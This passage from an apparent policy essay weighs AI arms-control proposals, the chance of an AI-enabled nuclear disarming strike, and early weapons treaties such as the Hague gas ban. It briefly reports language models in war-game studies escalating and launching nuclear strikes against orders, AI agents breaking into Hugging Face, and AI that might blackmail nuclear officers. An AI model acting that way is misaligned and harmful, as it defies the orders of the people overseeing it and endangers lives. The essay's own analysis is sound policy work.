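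The criteria are more useful for comparing proposals than for predicting whether any one of them will succeed. Scharre and Lamberth give no formula for weighing a weapon's horror against its military value, and once a weapon has been banned, it is easy to conclude that it had little military value. Governments would have to judge the military value of AI before they had much experience with it.

### Autonomous weapons that target people

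Some campaigners want to ban weapons that choose and attack human beings without further human action. Many people abhor the idea of a machine deciding to kill someone, which makes a ban more desirable. But these weapons resist jamming, which has made them valuable in Ukraine. Both sides there already use autonomous drones, so a ban would no longer be early.

The line between targeting people and targeting objects is also hard to draw. The Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia used software trained to recognise propane tanks, so a ban on targeting people might not have covered it. A weapon that attacks only vehicles still kills the people inside them. If states allowed autonomous attacks on vehicles but not on people, ordinary recognition errors would cause unintended violations, and the victim could not easily tell a mistake from cheating.

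Verification is even harder. Lamberth and Scharre note that a "smart" weapon may look like a "dumb" one, and that a state could update its software as soon as inspectors left. They suggest regulating physical features that outsiders can see. A treaty could ban all small armed drones, whatever software they carry, much as Cold War treaties limited whole classes of missile because the warheads were harder to check. This would solve the inspection problem, but it would ban a far more valuable weapon, which neither Ukraine nor Russia could accept during the war. Many other states would also have to join, since the parts are cheap and widely sold.

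A ban limited to weapons designed to hunt people might do better among states at peace. Like the ban on blinding lasers, it could define the weapon by its purpose and make owning one shameful. But armies would give up much more with autonomous drones than with blinding lasers, which offered little that they couldn't get in other ways. Lamberth and Scharre think it would be easier to start with rules for how crewless ships should behave near other vessels, because other navies could see whether the ships complied.

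### AI in nuclear launch decisions

A rule that only humans may decide to launch nuclear weapons has much better prospects. A launch caused by faulty software could be the worst accident in history, and few leaders would want to hand their authority to a machine. Only the nine nuclear powers would have to join, and a government can keep the rule without falling behind in AI generally.

AI might still influence a launch without making the decision. If it sorts the radar and satellite data, a president may have only minutes to question its conclusion that an attack is under way. An American declaration of February 2023, which Péczeli quotes, therefore asks for human control over actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. This wording covers more than a ban on automatic launch would, but it is less clear, because a government could dispute which information is critical.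 Fujimoto and Benz report that the Pentagon's plan to link its command networks, which uses AI to help organise incoming information, extends to nuclear command.

Researchers have run simulations in which language models act as national leaders. All five models in a 2024 study tended to escalate, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes. A 2025 study of twelve newer models found that some launched nuclear strikes against orders. These were games with general-purpose chatbots that are now several generations old, so they don't show how a purpose-built military system would behave. But the results give governments a reason to keep such models away from launch decisions until someone understands why they behave this way.

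No outsider could see whether a rival had kept the promise. This may not matter much for most states, since keeping it is in their own interest whatever the rival does. But a state that fears a strike on its leaders might secretly build a dead hand of the kind Goldstein and Salib describe, and its rivals might not find out until too late.

Péczeli also proposes that states promise not to launch cyber operations against each other's nuclear forces or NC3. This would make automatic launch less tempting, because leaders would be less afraid of losing contact with their forces. States would enforce the promise by threatening to respond in kind. That is the weakest part of the idea, because carrying out the threat would mean attacking a nuclear power's command system during a crisis.

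### Training the most capable general systems

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, have drafted a treaty against the "premature" creation of artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They mainly fear that nobody could control such a system, whichever country built it, and that it could cause human extinction. They say the treaty would stop dangerous progress while letting people keep using current, safe applications.

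The United States and China would lead the agreement through an Executive Council and try to bring in every other country. The draft has four main parts:

- **Training.** States would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither.
- **Chips.** Governments would locate existing AI chips and track new ones. Anyone with computing power greater than that of 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility.
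- **Research.** States would forbid work that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify, but would allow narrow applications such as self-driving cars.
- **Enforcement.** Members would restrict chip exports to countries that stayed out and put pressure on violators through diplomacy and sanctions. If that failed, they could disrupt a dangerous project by other means.

The ban on research is the most controversial part, and Scher and colleagues say they regret having to include it. They estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 1.2 × 10²² after four years (10²⁴ ÷ 3⁴) and fall below the monitoring threshold a few months later. A limit on computing power alone would slow progress for a while but not stop it, as Finke also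 notes.

The draft does well on several of Scharre and Lamberth's tests. Its limit is clear because it is a number of operations, advanced chips are physical objects from a few suppliers, and two governments could achieve most of the effect. But the draft is early only in that superintelligence doesn't exist yet. The chips, data centres and companies already exist, and the limit of 10²⁴ operations is below the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ that Scher and colleagues estimate went into DeepSeek's R1. Stopping now would impose large losses on an existing industry, much as a late treaty does.

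Whether the treaty is desirable depends on what governments believe about the danger. In the worked example, a 10 percent chance of losing six times the prize was enough to stop even a side that was certain to win. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the risk of extinction from future AI at around 10 percent, and almost anyone would consider extinction a greater loss than six times the prize. The treaty would also change the choice that traps states in Tan's suicide region, where a country that holds back alone still suffers from its rival's accident. But a president who thinks the risk is tiny, or that only careless countries run it, will see a ban mainly as giving up a winning position. Scher and colleagues concede that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in 2025 to sign, and they propose starting with transparency measures and building up to the full treaty.

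They would lift the ban once researchers had a record of solving control problems over several years and broadly agreed that their methods worked, which could take decades. Finke would instead set a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. He would also let a state withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a leading data centre. This exit might persuade a cautious leader to sign, but it would give other states little time to react if that leader withdrew.

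### The push for a ban, and the main objection

*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes bills in the United States and Britain that would ban the technology. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American bill on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). A Hong Kong report, *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* (HK01), says the bill would also suspend work on models above 10²⁵ operations until the department had a safety review in place, and direct the government to seek international agreements.

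The bill shows how hard it is to define what to limit. Its compute limit is ten times the draft treaty's, and it counts a system as superintelligent if it outperforms humans in most fields, not all. It also forbids systems that show warning signs such as unauthorised cyberattacks, which might already cover the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes a looser arrangement in which AI companies would agree on limits to how far their systems may surpass people, and raise those limits as safeguards improve. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that laboratories can't easily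 compare their perplexity scores, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits. As it stands, it isn't clear enough to serve as a treaty between rivals.

The main objection to a ban is that a hostile government might build the system anyway. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and whose company would lose a great deal from a ban, wants American laws that slow AI development without halting it (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). He calls a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first (quoted in Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*). He also cites AI's benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely. His plan would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop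 its successors. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that he would combine such rules with tight controls on chip sales to China, to keep the American lead while companies work on safety.

The objection is strong against a ban in only one country. Scher and colleagues themselves estimate that a Chinese company would catch up after about six months of an American pause. The Sanders bill would have this weakness until other countries signed similar agreements. A joint treaty would also bind China, so the objection would then depend on whether China would cheat and whether anyone would notice in time. Amodei's plan has a similar but smaller problem. If Chinese companies didn't wait too, a 90-day delay could use up as much as three months of a seven-month lead with each new generation of models.

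Some critics also fear that enforcing the treaty would make free countries less free, since governments would have to track chips and monitor researchers. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse these powers, but reply that superintelligence controlled by a handful of people would be a greater threat to freedom. That is a reasonable answer if superintelligence is close. If it is decades away or impossible, the treaty would bring the surveillance and the lost benefits without preventing any disaster.

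## Could AI disarm a nuclear-armed state?

The case for sabotaging or outracing a rival's AI is strongest if that AI could take away a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. An attacker would have to destroy the victim's submarines and mobile launchers, shoot down any missiles that survived, or stop the launch order from getting through, and probably do several of these together. Silos don't move, so the attacker already knows where to aim, and the victim may have to launch its silo-based missiles early or lose them.

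James Fearon thinks an AI-enabled disarming attack is very unlikely to work, and largely agrees with Edward Geist's book on the subject. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, explained why they are also sceptical in an interview recorded in November 2025 for the 80,000 Hours podcast. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) instead expects AI to make weapons so much cheaper to design and build that a country with a large lead in AI could realistically disarm a rival by the mid-2030s. His scenario requires only AI that can do most office work and programming, not superintelligence.

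### How reliable the attack would have to be

Even an attack that destroys 95 percent of its targets can leave some nuclear weapons intact. If the victim has 100 launchers, and each has an independent 95 percent chance of being destroyed, five should survive on average. The chance that none survives is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent.

If each surviving launcher carries three warheads and the attacker's missile defence stops 90 percent of warheads, each of those launchers has a 27 percent chance (1 − 0.9³) of getting at least one warhead through. The table shows the results for three levels of reliability.

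| Chance of destroying each launcher | Launchers expected to survive | Chance that none survives | Warheads expected to get through | Chance that none gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% | 1.5 | 26% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% | 0.3 | 76% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% | 0.03 | 97% |

An attacker that destroyed 95 percent of the launchers would almost certainly suffer retaliation if it had no missile defence, but a defence that was 90 percent effective would give it about a one-in-four chance of escaping. Pimpale therefore treats missile defence as essential to the plan. But no country has a defence close to that effective against a major nuclear power, and even with one, the attacker would need to destroy about 99.9 percent of the launchers to be fairly safe.

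### Finding submarines

Seawater blocks radar and almost all other electromagnetic signals, so navies search for submarines mostly by sound. Only low-frequency sound travels far underwater, and currents, temperature layers and the seabed distort it. The oceans cover tens of millions of square miles and are getting noisier as shipping increases, while submarines are getting quieter. Winter-Levy notes that nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they have collided with each other.

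AI could help find submarines by combining weak evidence from many sources and finding patterns that human analysts would miss. A submarine's steel hull slightly disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and a moving submarine may leave a faint wake on the surface that a radar satellite can detect in some conditions. Pimpale adds that lasers on satellites might detect even a stationary submarine down to about 200 metres, though only in clear weather.

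False alarms would still be a problem. Suppose a navy divides an ocean into 100,000 squares, ten of which contain a submarine. Its sensors detect 99 percent of submarines and raise a false alarm in only one empty square in a thousand. They would produce about 10 correct reports and 100 false alarms. If AI eliminated nine-tenths of the false alarms, about half the reports would be correct, up from about one in eleven. The other side could then undo this improvement with decoys that play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers.

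The attacker must also keep track of each submarine after finding it. A submarine moving at 10 km an hour could be anywhere within about 300 square km after an hour and about 180,000 square km after a day. Pimpale accepts that satellites would give only temporary positions, and expects underwater drones to follow the submarines. Winter-Levy points out that most such drones can't stay out for long or communicate secretly over long distances. Full coverage would also mean putting sensors in waters that the other side patrols, where it could remove or sabotage them.

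Submarines can become vulnerable for a time, as Soviet ones did during the Cold War. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow gaps, such as the one between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the open Atlantic. Russia and China can reduce this danger by keeping their submarines close to home and protecting them with their own underwater sensors.

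Winter-Levy cites the analyst Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years. That seems a reasonable forecast for a large fleet with access to the open ocean. Britain has less margin for error, because its only nuclear weapons are on submarines and it usually keeps just one on patrol. Against a larger fleet, an attacker would have to destroy every submarine. A single one can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy, so even a defence that stopped 90 percent of them would let 20 through.

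### Tracking mobile launchers

Russia and China also put long-range missiles on large trucks, which can hide in tunnels or under bridges and nets. Crews move them in short bursts, often at night or under cloud, though radar satellites work in both conditions. AI has a better chance of finding these trucks than of finding submarines. Spy satellites and aircraft already collect more images than people can examine, and China's public parades of its launchers give an opponent plenty of pictures for training software. Winter-Levy thinks AI could shrink the area an attacker has to search, and then bomb, by orders of magnitude.

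Information about a moving target quickly becomes useless. If a truck drives off at 40 km an hour just after a satellite sees it, and a warhead arrives 30 minutes later, the truck could be anywhere within a circle of about 1,260 square km. If the warhead takes only 10 minutes, the circle shrinks to about 140 square km. Roads and terrain reduce the real search area by limiting where the truck can go. Doubling the truck's speed quadruples the area of the circle, which is why Winter-Levy lists faster trucks among the cheap ways to protect a deterrent. A state can also build dummy trucks, cover roads with netting, dig tunnels or, in a crisis, attack the satellites.

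These measures work only if the trucks are out of their garages. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer study by Pimpale, argues that an attacker would do best to strike without warning in peacetime, when Russia and China keep their mobile launchers at known bases, most submarines are in port, and bombers are on runways. The attacker would then have to track only the few submarines at sea. This is the strongest part of Pimpale's case, because it removes much of the problem that sceptics describe. A government that feared such an attack could cheaply reduce the danger by keeping some of its launchers on the move at all times, though this would add wear to the trucks, tire their crews and raise the risk of accidents.

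### Intercepting the missiles that survive

Pimpale puts the accuracy of each of the 44 existing American interceptors at 55 percent. If the United States fired four at every warhead, it would have about a 96 percent chance of stopping each one, but it would run out of interceptors after 11 warheads. Its chance of stopping all 11 would be about 63 percent, even if the warheads came without decoys and the interceptors' failures were independent.

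AI could help interceptors tell warheads from decoys and reduce the cost of building interceptors. A defender could also avoid most decoys by hitting a missile while its engines are still burning, before it releases anything. The missile is also slower then, and its exhaust is easy to see. But its engines burn for only a few minutes, so the interceptor has to be close by, probably in orbit. Interceptors in low orbit keep circling the Earth, so most of them will be too far away when a missile takes off.

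A defender would therefore need a great many satellites. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates costs for Congress, assumed that stopping ten intercontinental missiles launched at once could take roughly 7,800 armed satellites, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Drag from the upper atmosphere would bring them down within about five years, so the United States would have to keep replacing them. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* gives CBO's price as $743 billion over 20 years, which works out to 780 satellites and about $74 billion for each missile. A critic quoted by Responsible Statecraft thinks it could take as many as 1,000 satellites per missile, and the online essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* puts the ratio above 1,600 for North Korea's Hwasong-18. The ratio depends heavily on how fast the missile's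 engines burn out and how certain the defender wants to be of stopping it.

CBO's estimate of $1.2 trillion over 20 years is for Golden Dome as President Trump first ordered it, with protection against every kind of missile attack. The Pentagon's current plan is smaller, and General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, estimates its cost at $185 billion over ten years. He said in September 2026 that the first stage would connect existing systems by 2028 to defend against a surprise attack on American leaders or an attack by a "rogue nation". The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that a second stage, due by 2035, would add newer technology such as directed-energy weapons. Washington Technology's *Golden Dome plan would cost $1.2 trillion, CBO finds* (2026) quotes CBO as saying that even the full system "would not be impenetrable",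 especially against a large attack by a major power.

The space interceptors may never fly in large numbers. In August, Guetlein announced that 12 contractors had passed the first ground tests, with flight tests to follow in 2027. But in December, Adevărul's *De ce scutul antirachetă „Golden Dome” al lui Trump riscă să aibă*, a Romanian report drawing on Bloomberg, said the Pentagon had dropped several companies, including SpaceX, from parts of the competition after poor results in that first stage. Guetlein has said he won't go ahead with the interceptors if they cost too much. The Senate's Republican leader thinks Congress is unlikely to approve the extra $18 billion Trump requested for 2027. The Democrats who take control of Congress in January doubt the country needs the system.

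Pimpale's proposal is far larger, with about 100,000 interceptors in space. At CBO's ratio and prices, they could stop about 128 missiles launched at once and would cost about $9.5 trillion over 20 years, which no government would pay. But if AI cut the cost by nine-tenths, it would fall to less than $50 billion a year, which the United States could afford.

The rival could respond by building more missiles, and each extra one launched at the same time would still require more than $7 billion of extra satellites. For a defender relying on satellites alone, that race looks hopeless. If a first strike destroyed 95 percent of the launchers, however, the rival would have to build 20 new ones to add a single survivor. The defender would then spend about $370 million on extra satellites for each new launcher, plus the cost of the weapons needed to attack it. At that price, the competition no longer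 clearly favours the side building missiles. If AI does cut costs that far, Pimpale is right that a first strike and a missile defence are much more dangerous together than separately.

Torpedoes such as Russia's Poseidon, or bombs smuggled in beforehand, would avoid the interceptors altogether.

### Stopping the launch order

An attacker could target nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the link between leaders and weapons, instead of the missiles themselves. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Winter-Levy and Lalwani, summarises their view that this may be the most plausible way to prevent retaliation. Leaders can shelter in a bunker 700 metres underground, but they still need a network to reach their forces.

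AI is already good at finding flaws in software. Pimpale cites Anthropic's Mythos model as an example, and thinks similar systems could confuse or delay a country's missile warning system even if they couldn't take it over. A delay of a few minutes could matter because a missile fired on a low path from a submarine off the coast could travel 2,000 km in about ten minutes, while he estimates that leaders need at least fifteen to assess an attack and order a response.

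Governments can make their systems harder to enter by disconnecting them from outside networks, which is called air-gapping. Fearon notes that nuclear weapon systems must already be air-gapped to a large extent. He suggests that states could protect the remaining radio links with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes held by both sender and receiver. They can also keep backup links. Air-gapped systems can still be breached through the updates and spare parts that people carry in.

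Fearon also points out that the effects of a successful cyberattack would probably be temporary. The missiles would still be there when communications came back, so the attacker would have to destroy them or overthrow the government in the meantime. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* accepts this but argues that a few minutes or hours of disruption could be enough to hunt down launchers that the first wave missed. A cyberattack is therefore most dangerous as part of a larger strike.

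Fearon admits he has no good answer to an AI that could blackmail or brainwash the officers who run the system, though a country facing such an AI would have more serious problems than its nuclear balance. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* predicts that leaders with their own AI advisers would resist such manipulation better than leaders without them.

States may also create new weaknesses by putting AI into their own nuclear command, control and communications. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) says the United States, China and Russia are racing to do so, and warns that leaders under stress tend to trust a machine's analysis over their own judgement. If a government relied on such a system, an attacker would have another target to deceive.

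### Why nobody can test the whole attack

The table is based on the assumption that each attempt to destroy a launcher succeeds or fails independently. In a real attack, many failures would have the same cause. If the software misclassifies a new kind of decoy as a launcher, it may do so everywhere. If one early shot alerts the victim, every remaining launcher may start to move.

Suppose an attack on 100 launchers has a 90 percent chance of going as planned, in which case each launcher has a 99.9 percent chance of being destroyed. There is a 10 percent chance that a hidden fault cuts that probability to 50 percent. On average, the attack destroys about 95 percent of the launchers. It has an 81 percent chance of destroying all of them, compared with 0.6 percent if each launcher had an independent 95 percent chance of being destroyed. But if the fault appears, about 50 launchers survive with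 150 warheads, and about 15 of those warheads get through a defence that stops 90 percent.

For the same average result, shared causes of failure therefore make both a perfect attack and a catastrophic failure more likely than the simple calculation suggests. But the attacker can't tell how likely the hidden fault is.

Engineers normally answer such questions by testing. To be 95 percent confident that a weapon works at least 99.9 percent of the time, they need about 3,000 tests without a failure. They could run that many tests on some parts of the attack, such as a satellite's image recognition. To be equally confident that the whole attack has less than a 10 percent chance of a shared fault, they would need 29 complete rehearsals against the real enemy without a failure, and they can't hold even one. Simulations would help, but they would include the attacker's mistaken assumptions about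 the enemy. Fearon contrasts such an attack with air traffic control, which is also complex but runs every day, so people can find and fix its faults. He doesn't see how any AI could reliably estimate the odds that a one-off attack with thousands of uncertain steps would succeed.

Lalwani describes the decision from a president's point of view. An AI system reports that it has located every Chinese nuclear weapon. The president has to trust that the system is right and that it has identified every decoy, and then order hundreds or thousands of nuclear strikes based on that report.

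The risk a leader would accept depends on the stakes. The stronger state in the earlier island dispute, with 10 to gain and 1,000 to lose, would accept about a 1 percent risk of war. If a badly weakened enemy could do only a tenth as much damage, the state would accept a risk of 10/110, or about 9 percent. In the table, an attack with 99.9 percent reliability leaves a 3 percent chance of retaliation, which is below that limit, but one with 99 percent reliability leaves a 24 percent chance, which is above it. A government that feared for its survival, or cared little about its own citizens, might accept a much higher risk.

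Pimpale thinks better accuracy could also weaken moral objections to an attack. If missiles landed within a few metres of their targets, an attacker could use much smaller warheads and might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. This could make leaders more willing to consider an attack, but it wouldn't make the attack more likely to succeed. Winter-Levy notes that the United States didn't attack the Soviet Union when it alone had nuclear weapons, partly because its leaders thought the public wouldn't tolerate an attack.

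Pimpale suggests that a state could reveal its advantage and expect the rival to give in without being attacked. But the rival would know about the attacker's doubts, and revealing the weapons would help the rival find ways to counter them. Winter-Levy adds that huge technological advantages didn't let the United States impose its will on Vietnam or the Taliban.

### How quickly AI could turn into hardware

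Fearon and Pimpale disagree more about timing than about physics. Pimpale accepts that a disarming strike has been almost impossible so far, but he attributes this to cost. The satellites, drones and interceptors needed for a strike all use technology that engineers already understand. If AI made them cheap before the rival could respond, the rival would be in danger. Winter-Levy agrees that the outcome depends on whether AI progress turns into a military advantage faster than the threatened state can adapt.

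Pimpale's evidence on cost comes from the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22 percent. Much of this is office work that AI might do. The remaining 31 to 51 percent goes to making and launching the rockets. Even if AI eliminated all the other costs, these would have to fall by about 70 to 80 percent to reach the tenfold reduction in total spending that Pimpale expects.

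His partial answer is that some of the production cost is also office work, and that the price of bought-in parts often reflects design and testing more than materials. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components. Still, savings would have to spread through the whole supply chain, and tens of thousands of satellites would have to be built and launched. A tenfold reduction is possible, but two companies' accounts don't show that it is likely.

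Physical work also limits how much AI can speed up a weapons programme. Suppose a programme takes ten years, eight for design and two for building and testing. If AI makes the design work 100 times faster, the programme takes just over two years. If building and testing took five of the original ten years, the programme would still take about five. Pimpale estimates that a country with a large enough lead in AI would take two to five years to build what it needed.

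The threatened state would have to respond in that time. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), writing for Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, warn in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that this could be difficult. The first Columbia-class missile submarine will take from 2020 to 2031 to build, and even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. They think it would be safer to prepare many different ways to retaliate than to keep repairing the existing ones, though they recognise that this could start an arms race.

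Other responses are much faster. Russia could load spare warheads onto its bombers within days, and any state with mobile launchers could move more of them out of their garages. China roughly tripled its stockpile in about four years without any help from advanced AI. A threatened state could also attack satellites or, as under MAIM, try to sabotage the leader's AI projects. Pimpale thinks the leader's AI would find answers to these measures faster than the threatened state could invent new ones. That may be true of measures that require new designs, but others, such as moving trucks and disconnecting computers, don't depend on inventing faster than the leader's AI.

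The gap between the two countries' AI matters as much as how fast the weapons can be built. Pimpale thinks the American lead is now about seven months. If the weapons took two years to build and the lead stayed the same, China would spend the last 17 months with AI at least as good as America's was when construction began, and could use it to design countermeasures. The leader would have a much better chance if AI-run research widened the gap, as Pimpale thinks it might. He also believes the gap has stayed small because researchers carry secrets between companies, and suggests that governments could stop them from doing so.

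*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* takes a position between the two camps. It argues that nuclear weapons give a country time, because an attacker is never quite sure of success, but that only a country with its own AI industry can use that time well. On that view, China could probably keep its deterrent. Russia has a far larger arsenal than China but almost no advanced AI, so it might become too poor and backward to keep up. Smaller nuclear powers would be the most exposed.

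This argument is more persuasive than a single answer for every nuclear state, but it may underrate how long a poor country can protect itself. North Korea has done so for years with a tiny economy, and Russia could buy or copy AI from China. The large American or Chinese arsenal looks safe from a rival whose AI is a few months ahead. A small arsenal could be at serious risk from a rival several years ahead, particularly if its owner noticed the gap late.

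How much warning a nuclear-armed state gets depends on what the attacker builds. No government can hide 100,000 interceptors or an ocean full of sensors, though it might lie about what they are for. Winter-Levy is more worried about software. If an American agency suddenly became much better at finding launchers in images it had already collected, China would see no change.

### Fear of an attack that may be impossible

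A state may act before it has proof that its deterrent has failed. Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of RAND based a 2018 paper on workshops with experts in nuclear weapons, government and AI. RAND's summary from the same year, *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability*, says that states may want the ability to strike first solely as leverage in negotiations. Their rivals can't be sure that they will never use it. Geist has since argued that such a strike would probably fail, but a rival's leaders may disagree, so the danger he and Lohn described remains.

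Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks that whether deterrence holds depends more on what leaders believe AI can do than on what it can actually do. Leaders who overestimate a rival's AI could launch the early strike that Brundage warns about. Overestimating their own could be just as dangerous, because a government that wrongly believes it has found every enemy missile may start a war it can't win.

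Fear can also lead to smaller changes that make war more likely, such as a policy of launching at the first sign of an attack. Suppose such a policy raises the chance of an accidental nuclear war from 0.01 percent a year to 0.5 percent. The risk over 20 years would then rise from about 0.2 percent to nearly 10 percent. The state would run that risk even if its rival could never have disarmed it. Pimpale expects governments to start making such changes before anyone finishes building the satellites and interceptors he describes.

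The threatened state can reduce the danger by making its forces more likely to survive an attack, for instance by keeping more submarines at sea, so that it doesn't have to launch in a hurry. The leading state can help by limiting the weapons most useful in a first strike. Proving that it hadn't improved its software would be much harder.

Something similar happened without AI. By the early 1980s, the US Navy was tracking almost all Soviet missile submarines, according to Pimpale. A secret American study in 1983 found that, on generous assumptions, the new MX missile might be able to destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. The United States didn't attack, but in the same decade the Soviet Union put into service Perimeter, a system that could pass on the order to retaliate if a first strike had killed the country's leaders.

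## Treaties signed before a weapon was in service

A treaty signed before either side had the weapon could spare both this kind of fear, if it held. The best evidence on whether such treaties hold comes from nine agreements signed between 1899 and 1995. Most still hold, but two covered weapons that armies already had, and several covered weapons that hardly anyone wanted. The bans on bombing from the air and on gas shells failed once the weapons proved useful.

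### Balloons and bullets

Tsar Nicholas II called a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, partly because he feared that an arms race with Germany would weaken the Russian economy. The delegates adopted declarations against three weapons.

A declaration from the 1899 Hague Peace Conference forbade states to drop explosives from balloons "or by other new methods of a similar nature". Austria had tried to bomb Venice from unmanned balloons in 1849, with little success, and the first Zeppelin airship didn't fly until 1900. Nobody knew how useful air attack would be, so the American delegates wanted a trial period. The text in Putney's *Declarations Of The Peace Conference At The Hague* limits the ban to five years. By the time governments renewed it in 1907, airships worked, and France, Germany and Russia didn't join the renewal. An Italian pilot dropped bombs on Ottoman forces in Libya in 1911,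 and German airships bombed Belgian and English towns in the first six months of the First World War. Scharre and Lamberth think the delegates didn't foresee how hard it would be to defend against air attack.

The ban on expanding bullets has worked much better, although British troops were already using them in colonial wars when it was signed. Britain, which made them at the Dum Dum arsenal near Calcutta, wanted to keep them and joined the ban only in 1907. *Against the Laws of Humanity*, a legal study of the ban, quotes it as covering bullets that "expand or flatten easily in the human body". The declaration has no inspections, but surgeons can often recognise the wounds, and an enemy can respond by using the same bullets. Armies also had an adequate substitute, the fully jacketed bullet. Most still issue it for their rifles, even though many police forces use expanding bullets.

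### Gas, from The Hague to Ypres

The third declaration, the *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, banned the use of poison gas shells in 1899, before any army had them. The parties promised not to use "projectiles the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". The promise applied only in wars between them, and it would lapse if a state outside the agreement joined the fighting. The declaration did not limit research, production or stocks, or provide for inspections.

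A legal commentary on the *Hague Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* traces the ban to old customary rules against poison, which the same conference also wrote into its general regulations on land war. Alfred Thayer Mahan, the American naval delegate and the ban's main opponent, argued that a future weapon might prove decisive without causing needless suffering. According to The Trench, a website on chemical and biological disarmament, defenders of chemical weapons were still using this argument after the war. The United States never accepted the declaration.

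Germany, France and Britain all joined the 1899 Hague declaration against projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. Yet all three looked into gas weapons before 1914 (Jones, 2015, *Understanding chemical warfare in the First World War*). The French army fired tear-gas rifle grenades from August 1914. German guns fired irritant shells at British troops at Neuve-Chapelle that October and at Russian troops at Bolimów in January 1915. 1914-1918-online's *Gas Warfare* describes all these attempts as ineffective. The shells at Neuve-Chapelle also contained shrapnel, so Germany could claim that spreading gas wasn't their only purpose.

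By then the western front was deadlocked and Germany was short of shells, but its dye industry, the largest in the world, could supply chlorine in bulk. The chemist Fritz Haber suggested releasing the gas from cylinders and letting the wind carry it. On 22 April 1915, German soldiers opened 5,730 cylinders along six kilometres of front near Ypres, in Belgium, and about 150 tonnes of chlorine drifted over the French trenches. The French line broke, but the German army had too few reserves in place to take full advantage.

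Lawyers and politicians on both sides knew that a cylinder isn't a projectile. When a member of the British parliament asked the following month whether any agreement forbade gas from other sources, the minister Harold Tennant conceded that the wording covered only projectiles, but added that the declaration was obviously meant to prevent the diffusion of gas (Hansard, 1915). In a semi-official German reply, reported under the headline *Defence of Use of Gas*, the Cologne Gazette argued that the agreement was meant to prevent unnecessary cruelty. It said that the enemy had flooded German positions in Flanders and that gas carried by the air was no worse than water.

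Each side also accused the other of starting the gas war. Payne (2012), in *The Rationale for and the Deployment of Poisonous Gas*, reports a German claim that France had entered the war with 30,000 gas shells. Because there had been no inspections before the war, neither government could settle who had started it, and each could present its own use of gas as retaliation.

The loophole made the gas attack at Ypres easier to defend in public, but it doesn't explain why the ban collapsed. Britain released chlorine at Loos five months later, and by 1916 French and German guns were firing shells of lethal gas, which the declaration plainly forbade. A ban on all gas, however released, would have covered Ypres, but the general rule against poison arguably covered it already and hadn't stopped anyone. By Jones's estimate, gas injured or killed half a million people in the war. Under its own terms,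 the declaration stopped binding anyone when the United States joined the war in April 1917.

Germany used poison gas at Ypres despite the risk of retaliation. Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria, who commanded a German army, had warned that the enemy would copy the method and have the prevailing wind in its favour. His superiors went ahead because they expected an early advantage. A government with a lead in military AI could make the same calculation.

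### Empty places and the weather

During the Cold War, three treaties kept weapons out of places where neither superpower had yet based any. Twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959. Seven states claimed parts of the continent, and in 1952 Argentine troops had fired over the heads of a British landing party, but no government badly wanted to base missiles there. The treaty forbids military bases, manoeuvres, weapons tests and nuclear explosions, but allows soldiers to support research. It has the strongest checks of all nine agreements, since its main members may send observers to any station at any time. No inspection has uncovered a weapons programme.

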